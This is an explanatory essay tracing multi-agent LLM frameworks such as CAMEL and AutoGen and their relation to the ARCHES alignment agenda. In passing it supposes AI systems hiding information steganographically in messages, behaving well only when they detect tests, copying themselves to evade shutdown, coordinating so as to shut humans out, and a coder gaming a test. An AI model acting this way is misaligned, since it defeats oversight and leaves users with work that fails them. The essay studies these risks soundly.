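# Where multi-agent LLM frameworks came from, and why alignment agendas had little part in them

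## What are multi-agent frameworks, and what is an alignment agenda?

A multi-agent framework is a software library for building applications in which several programs, each driven by a large language model, exchange messages and share the work on one task. Research groups and companies released the best-known frameworks between 2023 and 2025, and developers use them to write code, answer customers and search documents. Alignment research is the older effort to make AI systems do what the people they serve intend. Some of its publications are agendas, which list research problems whose solution should make AI systems safer. One agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), has a section on one person delegating to several AI systems.

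An alignment agenda had therefore already identified this area before the frameworks appeared. Some of the framework papers cite alignment work, so it would be wrong to say that their builders simply ignored the agenda. Testing a more careful version of that claim requires some definitions.

### From language model to agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes in text and returns text. It keeps nothing from one call to the next unless someone feeds the earlier text back in, and it cannot open a file or run a program on its own.

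Developers usually put standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of whatever the user types. The system prompt sets the model's job for the whole conversation. In *Agent Development Kit*, which introduced Google's framework of that name, Huizenga and Yang (2025) told one agent to greet the user and do nothing else.

A tool call connects the model to other software. The developer writes an ordinary function and describes it to the model. If the model's output contains a request for that function in an agreed format, the surrounding program runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. In Huizenga and Yang's example, the function looks up the weather. When a user asks about London, the model outputs the function's name and the city. The program finds London in a small table of made-up data and returns a line reporting cloud and 15°C, which the model uses to write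 a reply. A rule or a person can intervene after the model requests a function and before the program runs it.

An LLM agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop to choose and carry out each step of a task, often with tools. Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK*, from September 2025, describes the loop as gathering context, acting, checking the work and repeating.

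Builders and safety researchers can mean different things by "agent". In *OpenAI Agents SDK*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) described an agent in OpenAI's newly released toolkit as a class (a template in code) that gives a language model a system prompt and access to particular tools. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with over 100 contributing experts, defines an agent as a system that adapts as it performs complex tasks, uses tools and pursues goals with little or no human oversight. A developer can write the first kind of agent in a few lines of code, but whether it also meets the glossary's definition depends on the model, the tools and how long it runs unattended.

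### What the framework adds

A single agent needs little more than its loop. Several agents also need to communicate, so a framework passes messages between them and records what each has produced.

A multi-agent system also needs a way to choose which agent acts next. The developer can fix the order in advance, as in a Microsoft (2026) example where a copywriter drafts a slogan and a reviewer comments on it. A manager component can pick the next speaker during the conversation, an option in *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). Or the current agent can pass control to another, which developers call a handoff. In the sample code in OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025), a triage agent sends each customer either to a shopping assistant or to a support agent for refunds.

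The exchange also has to end, so Wu and colleagues let the developer cap the number of automatic replies, and by default they instruct the assistant agent to write TERMINATE when it has completed the task. Orchestration means deciding which agent acts next, on what input, and when the work stops.

For example, a woman who runs a sports club might want a tested program that reads her members' dates of birth and prints their ages. She could type the request into an application with three agents: a planner, a coder and a tester.

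1. The framework sends her request to the planner, whose system prompt tells it to break requests into steps and write no code. The planner returns a short plan: read each date, work out the age in completed years, reject dates in the future.
2. The framework adds the plan to the conversation and calls the coder. The coder returns a program that subtracts the year of birth from the current year.
3. The tester has a tool for running code. It tries a member born on 31 December 2000, with 7 October 2026 as today's date. The right answer is 25, because the birthday has not come round yet. The program prints 26, and the tester reports the failure.
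4. The framework passes the report to the coder, which returns a corrected program.
5. The tester runs its checks again, finds no failures and writes DONE. The framework has a rule to stop at that word, or after ten turns if the word never comes, and it hands the program to the woman.

The three agents can all run on the same model. Wu and colleagues build on the observation that one model can fill several roles when configured in different ways. The planner and the tester may differ only by a paragraph of instructions and the permission to run code.

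The club manager oversees three agents, an arrangement Critch and Krueger call single/multi delegation, meaning one human stakeholder and several AI systems. She reads only the final answer, not the five messages the agents exchanged. If the tester had made the coder's mistake and expected 26, the test would have passed, the tester would have written DONE, and the framework would have stopped as its rule required, with all three agents agreeing on a wrong program. She could ask the framework to consult her more often. This is usually called having a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews and approves actions before the system carries them out. AutoGen has a setting that requests human input at every round, but approving every round would take up much of the time she hoped to save.

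### Alignment, and the documents that set its problems

Alignment here means making AI systems do what the people they serve intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it slightly more broadly, to include human values and norms as well as intentions, and leaves open whether they belong to the developer, the user, a community or society at large. In the club example, a small alignment failure would be a coder that passed the test by printing 25 for every member. The program would satisfy the tester but be useless to the woman who asked for it.

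The same glossary defines control separately, as the ability to influence a system's behaviour, including by adjusting or halting it. The ten-turn limit is a crude form of control. It would halt a runaway conversation but would not make the agents pursue what the club manager intended.

An alignment agenda is a document that describes open problems of this sort for researchers and explains why they are worth solving. It differs from a technical standard, which sets requirements for products, and from an experimental paper, which reports a result. ARCHES, by Critch and Krueger, is a good example. For each of its 29 research directions, it gives a motivating scenario, some existing research to build on, and a discussion of harmful side effects that progress might have. It does not provide code for developers to install. It also lists five earlier agendas published between 2014 and 2018, including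 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).

Critch and Krueger say in their preface that their main audience is AI researchers who already have some interest in existential safety, by which they mean the prevention of human extinction. They invited others to join the discussion, but their primary goal was not to argue that an AI catastrophe is likely or that preventing one should override other ethical priorities. An agenda written mainly for these researchers can reach them and still be unknown to a team that writes software libraries.

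Later agendas have addressed a wider audience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with Casper and Mindermann (2026) as lead writers and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is addressed to scientists, developers and policymakers. Its priorities include adversarial testing of several agents working together, and a companion report on managing risks from agents draws on practices that AI companies already follow. Even so, the contributors warn that practice lags behind the state of the art. They hold that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not suffice unless developers also have stronger incentives to adopt them.

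### From ARCHES to the vendor toolkits

The main releases came in this order.

- June 2020: Critch and Krueger publish ARCHES.
- March 2023: *CAMEL* (2023) appears, a research framework in which language models work on a task by playing assigned roles in a conversation.
- August 2023: two more research frameworks follow. *MetaGPT* (2023) gives its agents job titles such as product manager, architect and engineer, together with standard operating procedures from human workplaces. AutoGen comes from Microsoft Research and three universities and treats the whole application as a conversation between agents.
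- 2024: OpenAI releases Swarm, an experimental toolkit.
- March 2025: OpenAI replaces Swarm with the Agents SDK (SDK stands for software development kit). It still develops the product. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026), from April 2026, added closed-off workspaces in which agents can run commands.
- April 2025: Google launches the Agent Development Kit. Google made version 2.0 for the Python language generally available in May 2026, and Laforge (2026), in *Announcing ADK for Kotlin 1.0*, announced that September that the edition for Kotlin, another programming language, had moved from an early version to general release.
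- September 2025: Anthropic renames its Claude Code SDK the Claude Agent SDK, on the ground that the software behind its coding product can run many other sorts of agent.
- October 2025: Microsoft introduces its Agent Framework, which merges AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, another of the company's libraries. Version 1.0 follows in April 2026. AutoGen itself gets no new features, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, though Microsoft continues to fix bugs and security holes in it.

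ARCHES was thus in print two years and nine months before the earliest of these frameworks, so it could have influenced them, but the dates cannot show whether it did. The early papers are the best place to look for any influence, because the later commercial toolkits build on earlier projects. OpenAI presents the Agents SDK as an improvement on Swarm, and Microsoft credits the orchestration patterns in its Agent Framework to Microsoft Research and AutoGen. Software that Microsoft now supports for business customers therefore retains choices that a research team made in 2023, and an alignment idea that was missing from the early papers also missed its easiest way into the later products.

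### Mention, borrowing and design

Saying that research "influenced" a piece of software can mean very little or a great deal. Suppose a safety researcher publishes an article on AI systems that check each other's work. She argues that the checker should never see the other system's explanations, because a fluent explanation may lead it to accept a mistake. The team behind the planner, coder and tester framework reads her article.

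The team might only mention it, which means citing it in the related-work section of its next paper without changing anything. The tester would still receive everything the coder writes.

The team might instead add a page to its user guide that advises developers to hide the coder's explanations from the tester, and credit the article there. This is borrowing, because the team has taken the idea from the article and an outsider can trace it. The software still behaves as before for anyone who skips the page.

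Uptake reaches the level of design if the article leads the team to change the library so that the tester receives only the request and the finished program, a change the team would not otherwise have made. The project's discussion log might show that the framework forwarded the whole conversation to the tester until a team member brought the article to a meeting.

The evidence gets harder to find at each level. A bibliography is enough to establish a mention. Establishing borrowing requires an acknowledgement, or an idea distinctive enough that the team is unlikely to have arrived at it independently. Establishing an influence on design requires knowing what the team would have built otherwise, and usually only version histories, design notes or the builders' own testimony can show that.

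A reference list alone cannot prove influence, because researchers also cite work to sketch a background, satisfy a reviewer or show that they know the field. *CAMEL* cites Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, but that citation doesn't show that a book of robot stories determined how the software works. It also cites a 2015 paper by Jacob Andreas and Dan Klein with "alignment" in its title. That paper is about how a program can follow instructions in ordinary language, and "alignment" there means matching words to actions and surroundings. Measuring the influence of safety research by counting such titles would wrongly include it.

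A missing reference is also weak evidence. OpenAI's announcement of the Agents SDK has no reference list, but it names three tools for checking data and documenting code as inspirations (Pydantic, Griffe and MkDocs). This is a fair hint about where the team looked for ideas, but companies do not write product announcements to record their influences, and ideas also spread through conversation, hiring and older libraries.

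Similarity between ideas can also be misleading evidence of influence. Critch and Krueger expected researchers to pursue many of their directions for reasons unrelated to existential safety, so a framework could contain something very like an ARCHES proposal without having drawn on it. Even a shared term is poor evidence. The ninth direction in ARCHES concerns "shutdown and handoff", which Critch and Krueger class under one person's control of one AI system. Handoff is also a central term in OpenAI's toolkit, where developers use handoffs to route a customer from one agent to another.

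## What did ARCHES propose for one person directing many AI systems?

Critch and Krueger sort their 29 research directions by how many people delegate a task and how many AI systems receive it. Twelve directions concern single/single delegation, meaning one person and one system. Eight, numbered 13 to 20, concern single/multi delegation, in which one person directs several systems, as the club manager does with her planner, coder and tester. Five concern several people who share one system, and the last four concern several people and several systems. A company or government agency can count as one person if its members agree well enough that an AI system could treat it as a single human. Critch and Krueger do not specify when an institution meets that condition.

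In each case, Critch and Krueger look at three human abilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey what it should do, whether through code, training data or a typed request. Control is the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation when the first two have failed, for example by shutting the system down. They treat unplugging a machine as a special case, even if it can be seen as an instruction interpreted by the laws of physics, because it overrides anything typed at the keyboard.

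ARCHES repeatedly compares a person directing AI to a chief executive, Alice, directing an employee, Bob. Alice has to know what Bob can do and explain her wishes in a way he will understand. She also needs to be able to cancel his building pass if he starts behaving erratically, even if he means well.

### Why they speak of delegation

Earlier agendas called the single/single problem alignment, and Critch and Krueger accept the word for that case. They avoid it for the whole subject because its meaning becomes unclear as the number of people or systems grows. If one person uses several systems, "aligned" could mean that each system does what she wants or that the group as a whole does. Each system can do what she wants without the group doing so. For example, the club manager's coder and tester might both follow their instructions and still produce a wrong program together. When several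 people disagree, it is even harder to say what an aligned system would do.

Delegation is something people do, so the word applies to any number of people and machines, and it keeps responsibility with the people. The same relationship could be called assistance from the machine's side, but Critch and Krueger treat humans as "the primary seat of agency" so that their arguments don't depend on an AI system having a point of view.

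The word does not supply a standard of success, however, so ARCHES uses an outcome that nearly everyone wants, the survival of the human species. Its main concern is "prepotent AI", technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of people could stop or reverse once it was deployed. The motivating scenarios describe how progress could help prevent a prepotent system that humanity would not survive.

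ARCHES describes two opposite risks when one person directs many AI systems. The systems might coordinate badly and together produce pollution or use up energy on a scale nobody intended. Or they might coordinate so unexpectedly well that a group of them could bargain with states or powerful corporations.

### A formal model of a team

Critch and Krueger count AI systems as separate when they run on physically or virtually separate computing units, with connections that are fast within each unit and comparatively slow between units. They resist treating a group of these systems as a single large agent because that would hide the hard problems of dividing up the work and deciding how much freedom to leave each unit.

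For these problems, ARCHES recommends the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Bernstein and colleagues introduced in 2002. It describes a team whose members share one goal but each see only part of the situation. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, define it by nine components and illustrate it with a standard test problem. Two agents stand in a hallway with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure is behind the other, and neither agent can see what its partner does.

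- *n* is the number of agents, here two.
- *S* is the set of states the world can be in. The tiger is on the left or on the right.
- *A* is the set of joint actions, one action for each agent. Each can listen, open the left door or open the right door, which makes nine combinations.
- *T* is the transition function. It gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action. The tiger stays put while both agents listen. After anyone opens a door, it is equally likely to be behind either one.
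- *R* is the reward function, which assigns a number to each pairing of a state with a joint action. The team earns more if both agents open the treasure door together, and the penalty for the tiger's door is milder if they open it together.
- *𝒪* is the set of joint observations. Each agent hears the tiger on the left or on the right, so there are four combinations.
- *O* is the observation function, which gives the probability of each joint observation after a given joint action and the state it leads to. When both agents listen, each has an 85% chance of hearing the correct side, independently of the other. The chance that both hear correctly is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%.
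- *h* is the horizon, the number of steps the agents have.
- *b⁰* is the initial distribution over states, here an even chance of left and right.

A policy is a rule that gives an agent an action for every sequence of observations it might have received. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding one policy per agent that together maximize the expected total reward, *r*(0) + *r*(1) + … + *r*(*h* − 1). Whoever plans the policies knows the whole model, but each agent then acts only on its own observations. Since all the agents share the same *R*, they have no conflict of interest, and any reward they miss because they can't communicate is due to what each agent doesn't know.

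A smaller example by Oliehoek and colleagues quantifies that loss. They use abstract symbols, which are replaced here with lamps and buttons. After a first move that earns no reward, each agent sees its own lamp, which is either on or off, and presses a left or right button. The four combinations of lamp states are equally likely. The table gives the team's reward, listing the first agent's lamp and button first.

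| Lamps | left, left | left, right | right, left | right, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 2.0 |
| on, off | −0.6 | 4.0 | −1.3 | 3.6 |
| off, on | 3.1 | 4.4 | 1.1 | −2.9 |
| off, off | −1.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.4 |

If the agents can tell each other what they see before they press, they can choose the best pair of buttons in every row. Those pairs earn 2.0, 4.0, 4.4 and 2.0, so the expected reward is their average, 3.1.

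Without messages, each agent must choose a button using only its own lamp. The first agent's lamp is on in the top two rows and off in the bottom two, so it must press the same button in both rows of each pair. The second agent is limited in the same way, but its pairs are the first and third rows and the second and fourth. Each agent has four possible rules, which makes sixteen pairs of rules. In the best pair, the first agent presses right when its lamp is on and left when it is off, while the second always presses right. The rewards are then 2.0, 3.6, 4.4 and 1.0, an average of 2.75.

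The team has lost 0.35, or about 11%, even though both agents have the same goal and follow the best plan available to them. Most of the loss comes from the bottom row, where both lamps are off. The first agent should press right there and the second left, but the first agent cannot tell this row from the one above, where pressing left helps to earn 4.4.

Oliehoek and colleagues also prove that a longer delay before agents learn each other's observations never raises the best expected reward a team can achieve. The model's great weakness is how much computing it takes to find the best plan. In the tiger problem with two agents, two doors and four steps, each agent can have 15 different observation histories, counting the empty one at the start. With three actions available after each history, an agent has 3¹⁵ possible policies, about 14 million, and the two agents together have some 206 trillion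 pairs. The slowest of three methods that Oliehoek and colleagues tried took almost five days of computing to find the best pair, and the fastest took just under an hour.

A developer could not hope to solve the model for a realistic fleet. Critch and Krueger have the more modest aim of stating exactly what a team should achieve, so that researchers can prove theorems about a coordination method or test it against others. The person who delegates appears in the model only through *R*. The basic model takes *R* as given, but the club manager may be unable to write down everything she wants. ARCHES mentions variants that add uncertainty about the reward.

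### Understanding what the systems do together

In Direction 13, rigorous coordination models, ARCHES calls for a theory of teams to match the standard theory of individual choice. The standard theory, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, interprets a single agent as maximising the expected value of some quantity, given its beliefs. A theory of teams would also need to represent communication between members and norms, meaning constraints on each member that keep the group working. For example, people don't expect a colleague to pursue even a good cause at all costs, and groups tend to work better because their members respect laws and customs.

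Critch and Krueger point to two bodies of machine-learning research to build on. In one, a central process trains all the agents, which then act separately. Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2016) trained a team as one large neural network with narrow channels between its members, and on four tasks it beat both versions with no communication and fully connected versions. This does not contradict the theorem about delays, which compares the best possible plans, because a learning process may never find the best plan and extra connections can make the search harder. In the other body of work, each agent learns for itself. For example, Tampuu and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to play the video game Pong, with both losing points when either missed the ball. None of this research came with a theory of how coordination ought to work. Critch and Krueger warn of a side effect, that AI systems might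 learn to coordinate so well among themselves that people lose any part in it. They think methods that let a human be one of the coordinating parties would be safer, and found the methods of 2020 poorly suited to that.

Direction 14, interpretable machine language, concerns the messages the systems send each other. Regulators already require companies to keep communications that an auditor can read, which makes corruption harder, though far from impossible. Critch and Krueger suggest a training scheme in which a person occasionally tries to read a message between two machines and heavily penalises both if she cannot understand it. Because these checks would be rare, a program built to follow human dialogue could supply more frequent feedback. They cite Lewis and colleagues (2017) as a model for keeping machine messages close to human language.

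Such a scheme has a weakness because it rewards messages people find satisfactory, and a misleading message can satisfy its reader. Machines might also learn to hide information inside innocent-looking messages, which is called steganography. Agents in the later frameworks write to each other in ordinary English, so people can read their messages, but those messages could still mislead or hide information.

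Readable messages might not reveal the relationship between two systems. Direction 15, relationship taxonomy and detection, addresses this problem. ARCHES gives the example of Alice and Bob, who produce a weekly newsletter. Alice insists on seeing it before Bob sends it out. She may doubt his judgment or his loyalty, or she may trust him completely and want others to know that she has approved the text. The words "cooperative" and "competitive" do not distinguish these cases. Critch and Krueger want measurable terms that do, so that developers could notice a hostile relationship or an unexpected coalition among AI systems in time to act.

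Critch and Krueger argue that failure here would also be informative, because researchers who found the relationships among powerful systems too complicated to manage could advise governments to permit at most one such system. If the relationships were manageable, the systems might keep one another in check. Existing research mostly consists of building learning agents, putting them in a shared environment and watching what happens. Leibo and colleagues (2017), for example, studied pairs of agents in situations where each is tempted to act selfishly. Critch and Krueger think that building agents before understanding how they will interact will become less safe as systems grow more capable, and they want a theory based on game theory or economics to go with the experiments.

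In Direction 16, interpretable hierarchical reporting, Critch and Krueger propose AI systems for the "middle management" role, writing reports for people or for other AI systems. The arrangement resembles that of a large company, whose head cannot follow thousands of employees. She instead meets a few managers, who summarise what their own subordinates have told them and supply details when she asks. If every manager can handle ten subordinates, three layers are enough to cover a thousand workers.

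Their reason is as much economic as technical. If AI systems can conduct business faster than anyone can check, governments and companies must either slow the systems down, and give up some of the profit, or let them run unsupervised. Cheap, readable reports would let them supervise the systems and give up less profit. Researchers had worked since the early 1990s on programs that split a plan into levels, and some treated each level as a separate agent. An experimenter could first let such levels learn what information to pass upwards, and then require that a person be able to read it. But Critch and Krueger admit that nobody knew how to guarantee that a report would be accurate and not merely plausible.

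### Telling them what to do

Critch and Krueger argue that a person directing many AI systems can't simply instruct each one in turn, because systems that each serve the person well individually can still get in one another's way. They suggest that a coordinator could help, one that takes no action in the world except to communicate. It can be included in a Dec-POMDP as one more agent.

Direction 17, hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning, is the counterpart of the reporting hierarchy, in which lower levels explain what they have done. Here, the lower levels send questions upwards when they lack the information or training to proceed safely. Financial auditing is the human parallel. California requires charities with a gross revenue of $2 million or more to have an independent accountant audit them every year. The state's tax board could not keep up if it tried to audit every company itself,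 so private firms do the checking as a layer between the board and the companies.

A designer of such a hierarchy can put people either only at the top or at most levels. Critch and Krueger prefer people at most levels, partly to preserve jobs and skills and partly because the law already has ways to hold individuals responsible for a defined post. They say explicitly that this means having people whom the authorities can punish. The technical obstacle is that a person can judge only a small fraction of what a fast machine does, so the machine must learn from sparse feedback. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already set out six approaches to that problem in 2016.

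ARCHES's warnings about the reporting and questioning directions mostly concern organisations. A company might install the hierarchy but leave out most of the people, to save time or escape accountability. The people who remain might care too little about rare disasters, or feel awkward about raising them. Research meant to improve supervision would then mainly have made the systems more capable. Better software could not prevent this, so the safety benefit of both directions depends on how the company staffs the system.

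Direction 18, purpose inheritance, deals with AI systems that create other AI systems. Just as a subsidiary may later abandon its parent company's mission, an AI system might serve its owner faithfully while producing "descendants" that do not. It might create them on purpose, by accident, or as somebody else's tool. Researchers could try to build systems that never create descendants, or systems that reliably pass their purpose on to whatever they create. Both approaches need a precise definition of creating a descendant, and Critch and Krueger acknowledge that no existing definition was both rigorous and usable in practice. Existing work consisted largely of mathematical studies of programs that reason about their successors, along with a toy environment in which Leike and colleagues (2017) observed whether learning agents modified themselves. A method for passing on the purpose of protecting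 humanity would probably work for other purposes too.

A still more speculative proposal, Direction 19, is human-compatible ethics learning. Many people feel loyal to the parents, teachers or country that gave them their abilities. Critch and Krueger ask whether an AI system could learn a similarly basic principle, such as reciprocity towards those who allowed it to exist, and derive good behaviour towards people from it. Such a principle might capture values that are hard to express as one person's preferences, like refusing to do something because it would be bad if everyone did it. The work they could cite was mainly about how hard it is to define related ideas such as responsibility and blame. They favour research in which agents learn to cooperate without a common trainer, because no one will ever train a human partner by the same process as the machine. They warn that the machines might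 learn to cooperate with each other and leave people out.

The last of the eight, Direction 20, starts from the fact that someone can copy an AI system and run it in many places at once. Critch and Krueger use the term self-indication uncertainty for a system's uncertainty about which copy it is. A voter who thinks of staying at home because he expects his party to win is in a similar position. Many other supporters may be reasoning the same way, and the party may lose. A program running on a thousand machines would likewise make a mistake if it chose an action as if only one copy would take it.

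The idea has a mathematical basis. Solving a Dec-POMDP is equivalent to solving a problem for a single agent that cannot carry memory from one step to the next. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) showed that each loss of memory can be treated as the creation of a new agent that has the same goal but is unsure which agent it is. A practical benefit might be that a system unsure whether it is still in a test would obey an order to shut down, since disobeying in a test could mean its developers never release it. But a system that can consider whether it is being tested might also find out, and behave well only during tests, which would make them worthless. Critch and Krueger describe both possibilities and do not claim to know which would prevail.

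### Stopping them

Critch and Krueger describe problems with one person controlling several AI systems but propose no research directions. The closest existing practice they found was computer network administration, where engineers can already shut down a faulty machine or put an idle one to sleep. Those methods rely on components that follow fixed rules, whereas AI systems may follow rules they have learned. Most of the published detail on network administration methods was also in patents, which generally don't explain a method well enough to teach it, only well enough to settle ownership disputes.

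Methods that work on one AI system can fail on a group in at least two ways. A shutdown procedure that is harmless for each system could be harmful when a person applies it to all of them at once, just as it is fairly safe for one doctor to take a day off sick but dangerous for patients if every doctor in the hospital does so together. Shutting down only some of the systems could also be dangerous, because the rest would be acting without others they depended on, like pilots taking off while the world's air traffic controllers were on strike. Critch and Krueger also ask what it would even mean to shut a system down if it could first send a copy of its code to another. They leave it to readers to find research that could begin to answer these questions.

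### How progress on one assistant could cause harm

Critch and Krueger argue against perfecting the single assistant before turning to groups, though the order of their directions might suggest that sequence. In their scenario, a breakthrough lets one person delegate safely to one AI system, while delegation among many people and many systems remains poorly understood. Companies use the breakthrough to release several products, each serving a different customer. The products then interact in markets and on networks, creating the many-party situation that researchers don't yet understand. Because the developers tested each product with its own user, they have not allowed for how the products affect each other. If the products are powerful enough, the resulting errors could be dangerous even though each product works as designed.

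The argument separates the benefits of research from those of deployment. Research on a single assistant should help later research on groups, but selling the assistant before that later research is ready can do harm. One can therefore accept the argument and still think work on single assistants is worthwhile, as long as work on groups keeps pace.

The safest premise is that products will multiply. A company can earn money by selling more copies of a successful system, and its rivals have good reason to reproduce what it can do. The more doubtful premise is that people will fail to manage the consequences by ordinary means such as laws and agreements. Critch and Krueger give examples on both sides. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading programs belonging to competing firms interacted and produced one of the most dramatic days in the history of financial markets. But governments agreed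 to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger, and a community of engineers with no formal hierarchy has long managed the rules computers use to communicate over the internet. Critch and Krueger do not predict which pattern AI will follow. They conclude that it is prudent to study the technical problems before the world needs the answers, which is easier to defend than the stronger claim that disaster will follow without such study.

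### The readers they had in mind

ARCHES is written mainly for researchers already interested in existential safety, but its preface also mentions readers who know the existing literature well and might find its grouping of the problems useful. In a September 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch said he wanted readers to spend a hundred pages treating extinction from AI as a real possibility, whether they put the chance at 30% or at 0.01%. He left out any argument about the probability so as not to divide them.

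He knew that this would put other people off. He said that someone who thinks extinction from AI is a ridiculous idea can read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* without discomfort, but that ARCHES would be hard going for anyone unwilling to consider the subject. His impression, which he called very rough, was that at least 30% of the AI researchers he talked to acknowledged the danger or were open to it, but only a single-digit percentage meant to do something about it.

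The research directions have a wider reach than this readership. Critch and Krueger chose them from very different areas of AI to avoid overlooking a way the technology might develop. They included topics that matter for more than safety or ethics, which fits their expectation that many of the directions would attract researchers with other motives.

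## How did role-play prompting become a way to coordinate agents?

*CAMEL*, by Guohao Li and four colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, started from a practical problem rather than the extinction risk that already worried Critch and Krueger's intended readers. In early 2023, a chat model could do a great deal, but only if a person kept telling it what to do next. That person had to read each reply, notice what was missing and write another prompt, which took time and often some knowledge of the subject. Someone who knew nothing about trading, for example, would struggle to write useful prompts for building a program that trades shares. Li's team asked whether a second model could take over the person's side of the conversation.

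Multi-agent frameworks used role-play prompting, which means instructing a language model to act as a named character or professional. For example, one copy of the model plays a customer and another plays an expert. The roles also determine which copy gives instructions and which carries them out, so they are a simple way to coordinate the agents.

### Two copies of one model

In *CAMEL*'s main example, a person supplies an idea, "develop a trading bot for the stock market", and chooses two roles, a stock trader and a Python programmer.

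A model call named the task specifier first turns the idea into a specific task. It is prompted to be creative and imaginative within a word limit. In the example, it returned a plan for a bot that scans social media for good and bad comments about a share and trades on the result. The person had not mentioned social media, so a model had made the main design decision before the work began. The basic procedure has no step for the person to approve that decision.

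Two agents then receive the specified task. The "AI user" plays the stock trader and gives instructions. The "AI assistant" plays the programmer and answers each instruction with a solution. Both run on gpt-3.5-turbo, which was the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

Their conversation follows a simple rule. Let *I*ₜ be the user's instruction at step *t*, *S*ₜ the assistant's solution, and *M*ₜ the record of all instructions and solutions so far. The next step is:

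- *I*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ). The AI user reads the record and writes a new instruction.
- *S*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*M*ₜ, *I*ₜ₊₁). The AI assistant reads the record and the new instruction, and writes a solution.
- *M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ ∪ {(*I*ₜ₊₁, *S*ₜ₊₁)}. The program adds the pair to the record.

In the trading example, the user first tells the assistant to install the necessary software libraries, and the assistant lists five with their install commands. After reading this, the user tells the assistant to import the libraries, then to set up access to Twitter, then to write a function that judges the tone of a tweet.

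People write prompts only at the start, after which the two models prompt each other. Li's team calls this method inception prompting. The name also fits the film *Inception*, in which thieves plant an idea in someone's mind, and the team introduces its description of the framework with a line from the film.

### What the prompts had to prevent

Two chat models left to talk to each other did not reliably get anything done. Li's team saw four kinds of failure in these conversations and wrote much of the prompt to prevent them.

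| Failure | Line in the prompt | Rule that ends the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Role flipping: the assistant starts giving instructions and the user follows them | "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" | The assistant gives an instruction |
| Repetition: the assistant hands the user's instruction back | Every reply must open with "Solution:" and give a specific answer | None |
| Empty promises: the assistant replies "I will…" and does nothing | The same line, which also asks for implementations and examples | None |
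| Endless thanks: the agents exchange thanks or goodbyes indefinitely | The user must send only an agreed end marker once the task is done | The marker appears, or the conversation reaches 40 messages |

Li's team explain their prompts line by line but don't give a remedy for repetition, so the match in the second row is an inference. Another line requires the assistant to end each solution with "Next request", which keeps the work going. In some of the endless loops, the agents wrote that they were stuck, but the loop continued because nothing in the conversation could stop the program.

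Besides the three stopping rules in the table, the conversation ends if the user gives no instruction for three rounds or if either agent reaches the model's limit on text length. The cap of 40 messages is meant to save money. The model has to read all the earlier messages to write each new one, so the cost grows with the square of the conversation's length, and 40 messages cost about four times as much as 20.

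None of the five rules requires a check that the solution works. The closest thing to a check comes when the AI user sends the end marker, but the AI user is a copy of the model that did the work. Li's team describe an optional critic, either a model or a person, that chooses between several proposed messages, but the standard procedure doesn't include one.

They also concluded that the assistant should not ask questions, because questions tended to lead to role flipping. The prompt for programming tasks forbids them. Critch and Krueger had wanted the opposite in Direction 17, where questions pass upwards. The ban made the conversation more orderly, but an assistant with an unclear instruction had to guess.

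### What the evaluation measured

To test the method at scale, Li's team had a model list 50 roles for the assistant, 50 for the user and ten tasks for each pairing, which gave 25,000 conversations. They drew 100 of these tasks at random and showed people CAMEL's solution and a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo, without saying which was which. People preferred CAMEL's solution in 76.3% of 453 responses and the single answer in 10.4%, and the rest were ties. With GPT-4 as the judge, CAMEL won 73% to 23% on the same tasks. It also won 76% to 24% on 100 programming tasks, which only GPT-4 judged.

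The preference is large, but the comparison was uneven. CAMEL's agents could exchange up to 40 messages, while the baseline had one attempt. A person who typed "continue" or "add more detail" to a single model several times might also have got a better answer, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of two roles from that of more computation. Li's team partly addressed this in an appendix, where they told the single model to think step by step. GPT-4, acting as judge, still preferred CAMEL by 68% to 28%, but that baseline also had only one reply.

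GPT-4, a stronger model than either agent, also turned each conversation into a finished solution before anyone judged it. Li's team did this because GPT-4 could take in longer texts and because the conversation format would have revealed which answer came from CAMEL. They call this step summarising, although their prompt tells GPT-4 to extract the full solution and not to summarise. GPT-4 did not edit the single answer this way, so its editing may account for some of the preference for CAMEL.

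One of CAMEL's sample tasks shows how a longer answer can look better than it is. A filmmaker wants a tool that analyses complicated footage and suggests cuts. The single answer lists six general steps. CAMEL's solution includes plausible code for splitting a video into frames, joining frames into a video and tracking faces, but it leaves the requested footage analysis and suggested cuts as possible further development.

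Another test in the appendix measures the prompt's contribution more directly. Li's team removed the lines that structure the exchange, including the rules on giving instructions and the format of solutions. GPT-4 preferred solutions from the full prompt by 75% to 25%. The shortened prompt still gave each agent its role and told it never to flip roles, so the test is evidence that the conversation rules help, but it doesn't show whether calling an agent a stock trader does.

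### Minsky, personas and training data

*CAMEL* opens with a quotation from *The Society of Mind*, in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued in the 1980s that intelligence arises from many different parts rather than from a single principle. Li's team cite the book again, alongside classical agent research, as early work on communication between agents, and the word "society" in their title echoes it. But they don't trace any rule or prompt to Minsky, and two copies of one general-purpose model are a poor match for his theory, in which the parts achieve together what none can do alone. On the scale set out earlier, Minsky's influence counts as a mention that also supplied some vocabulary.

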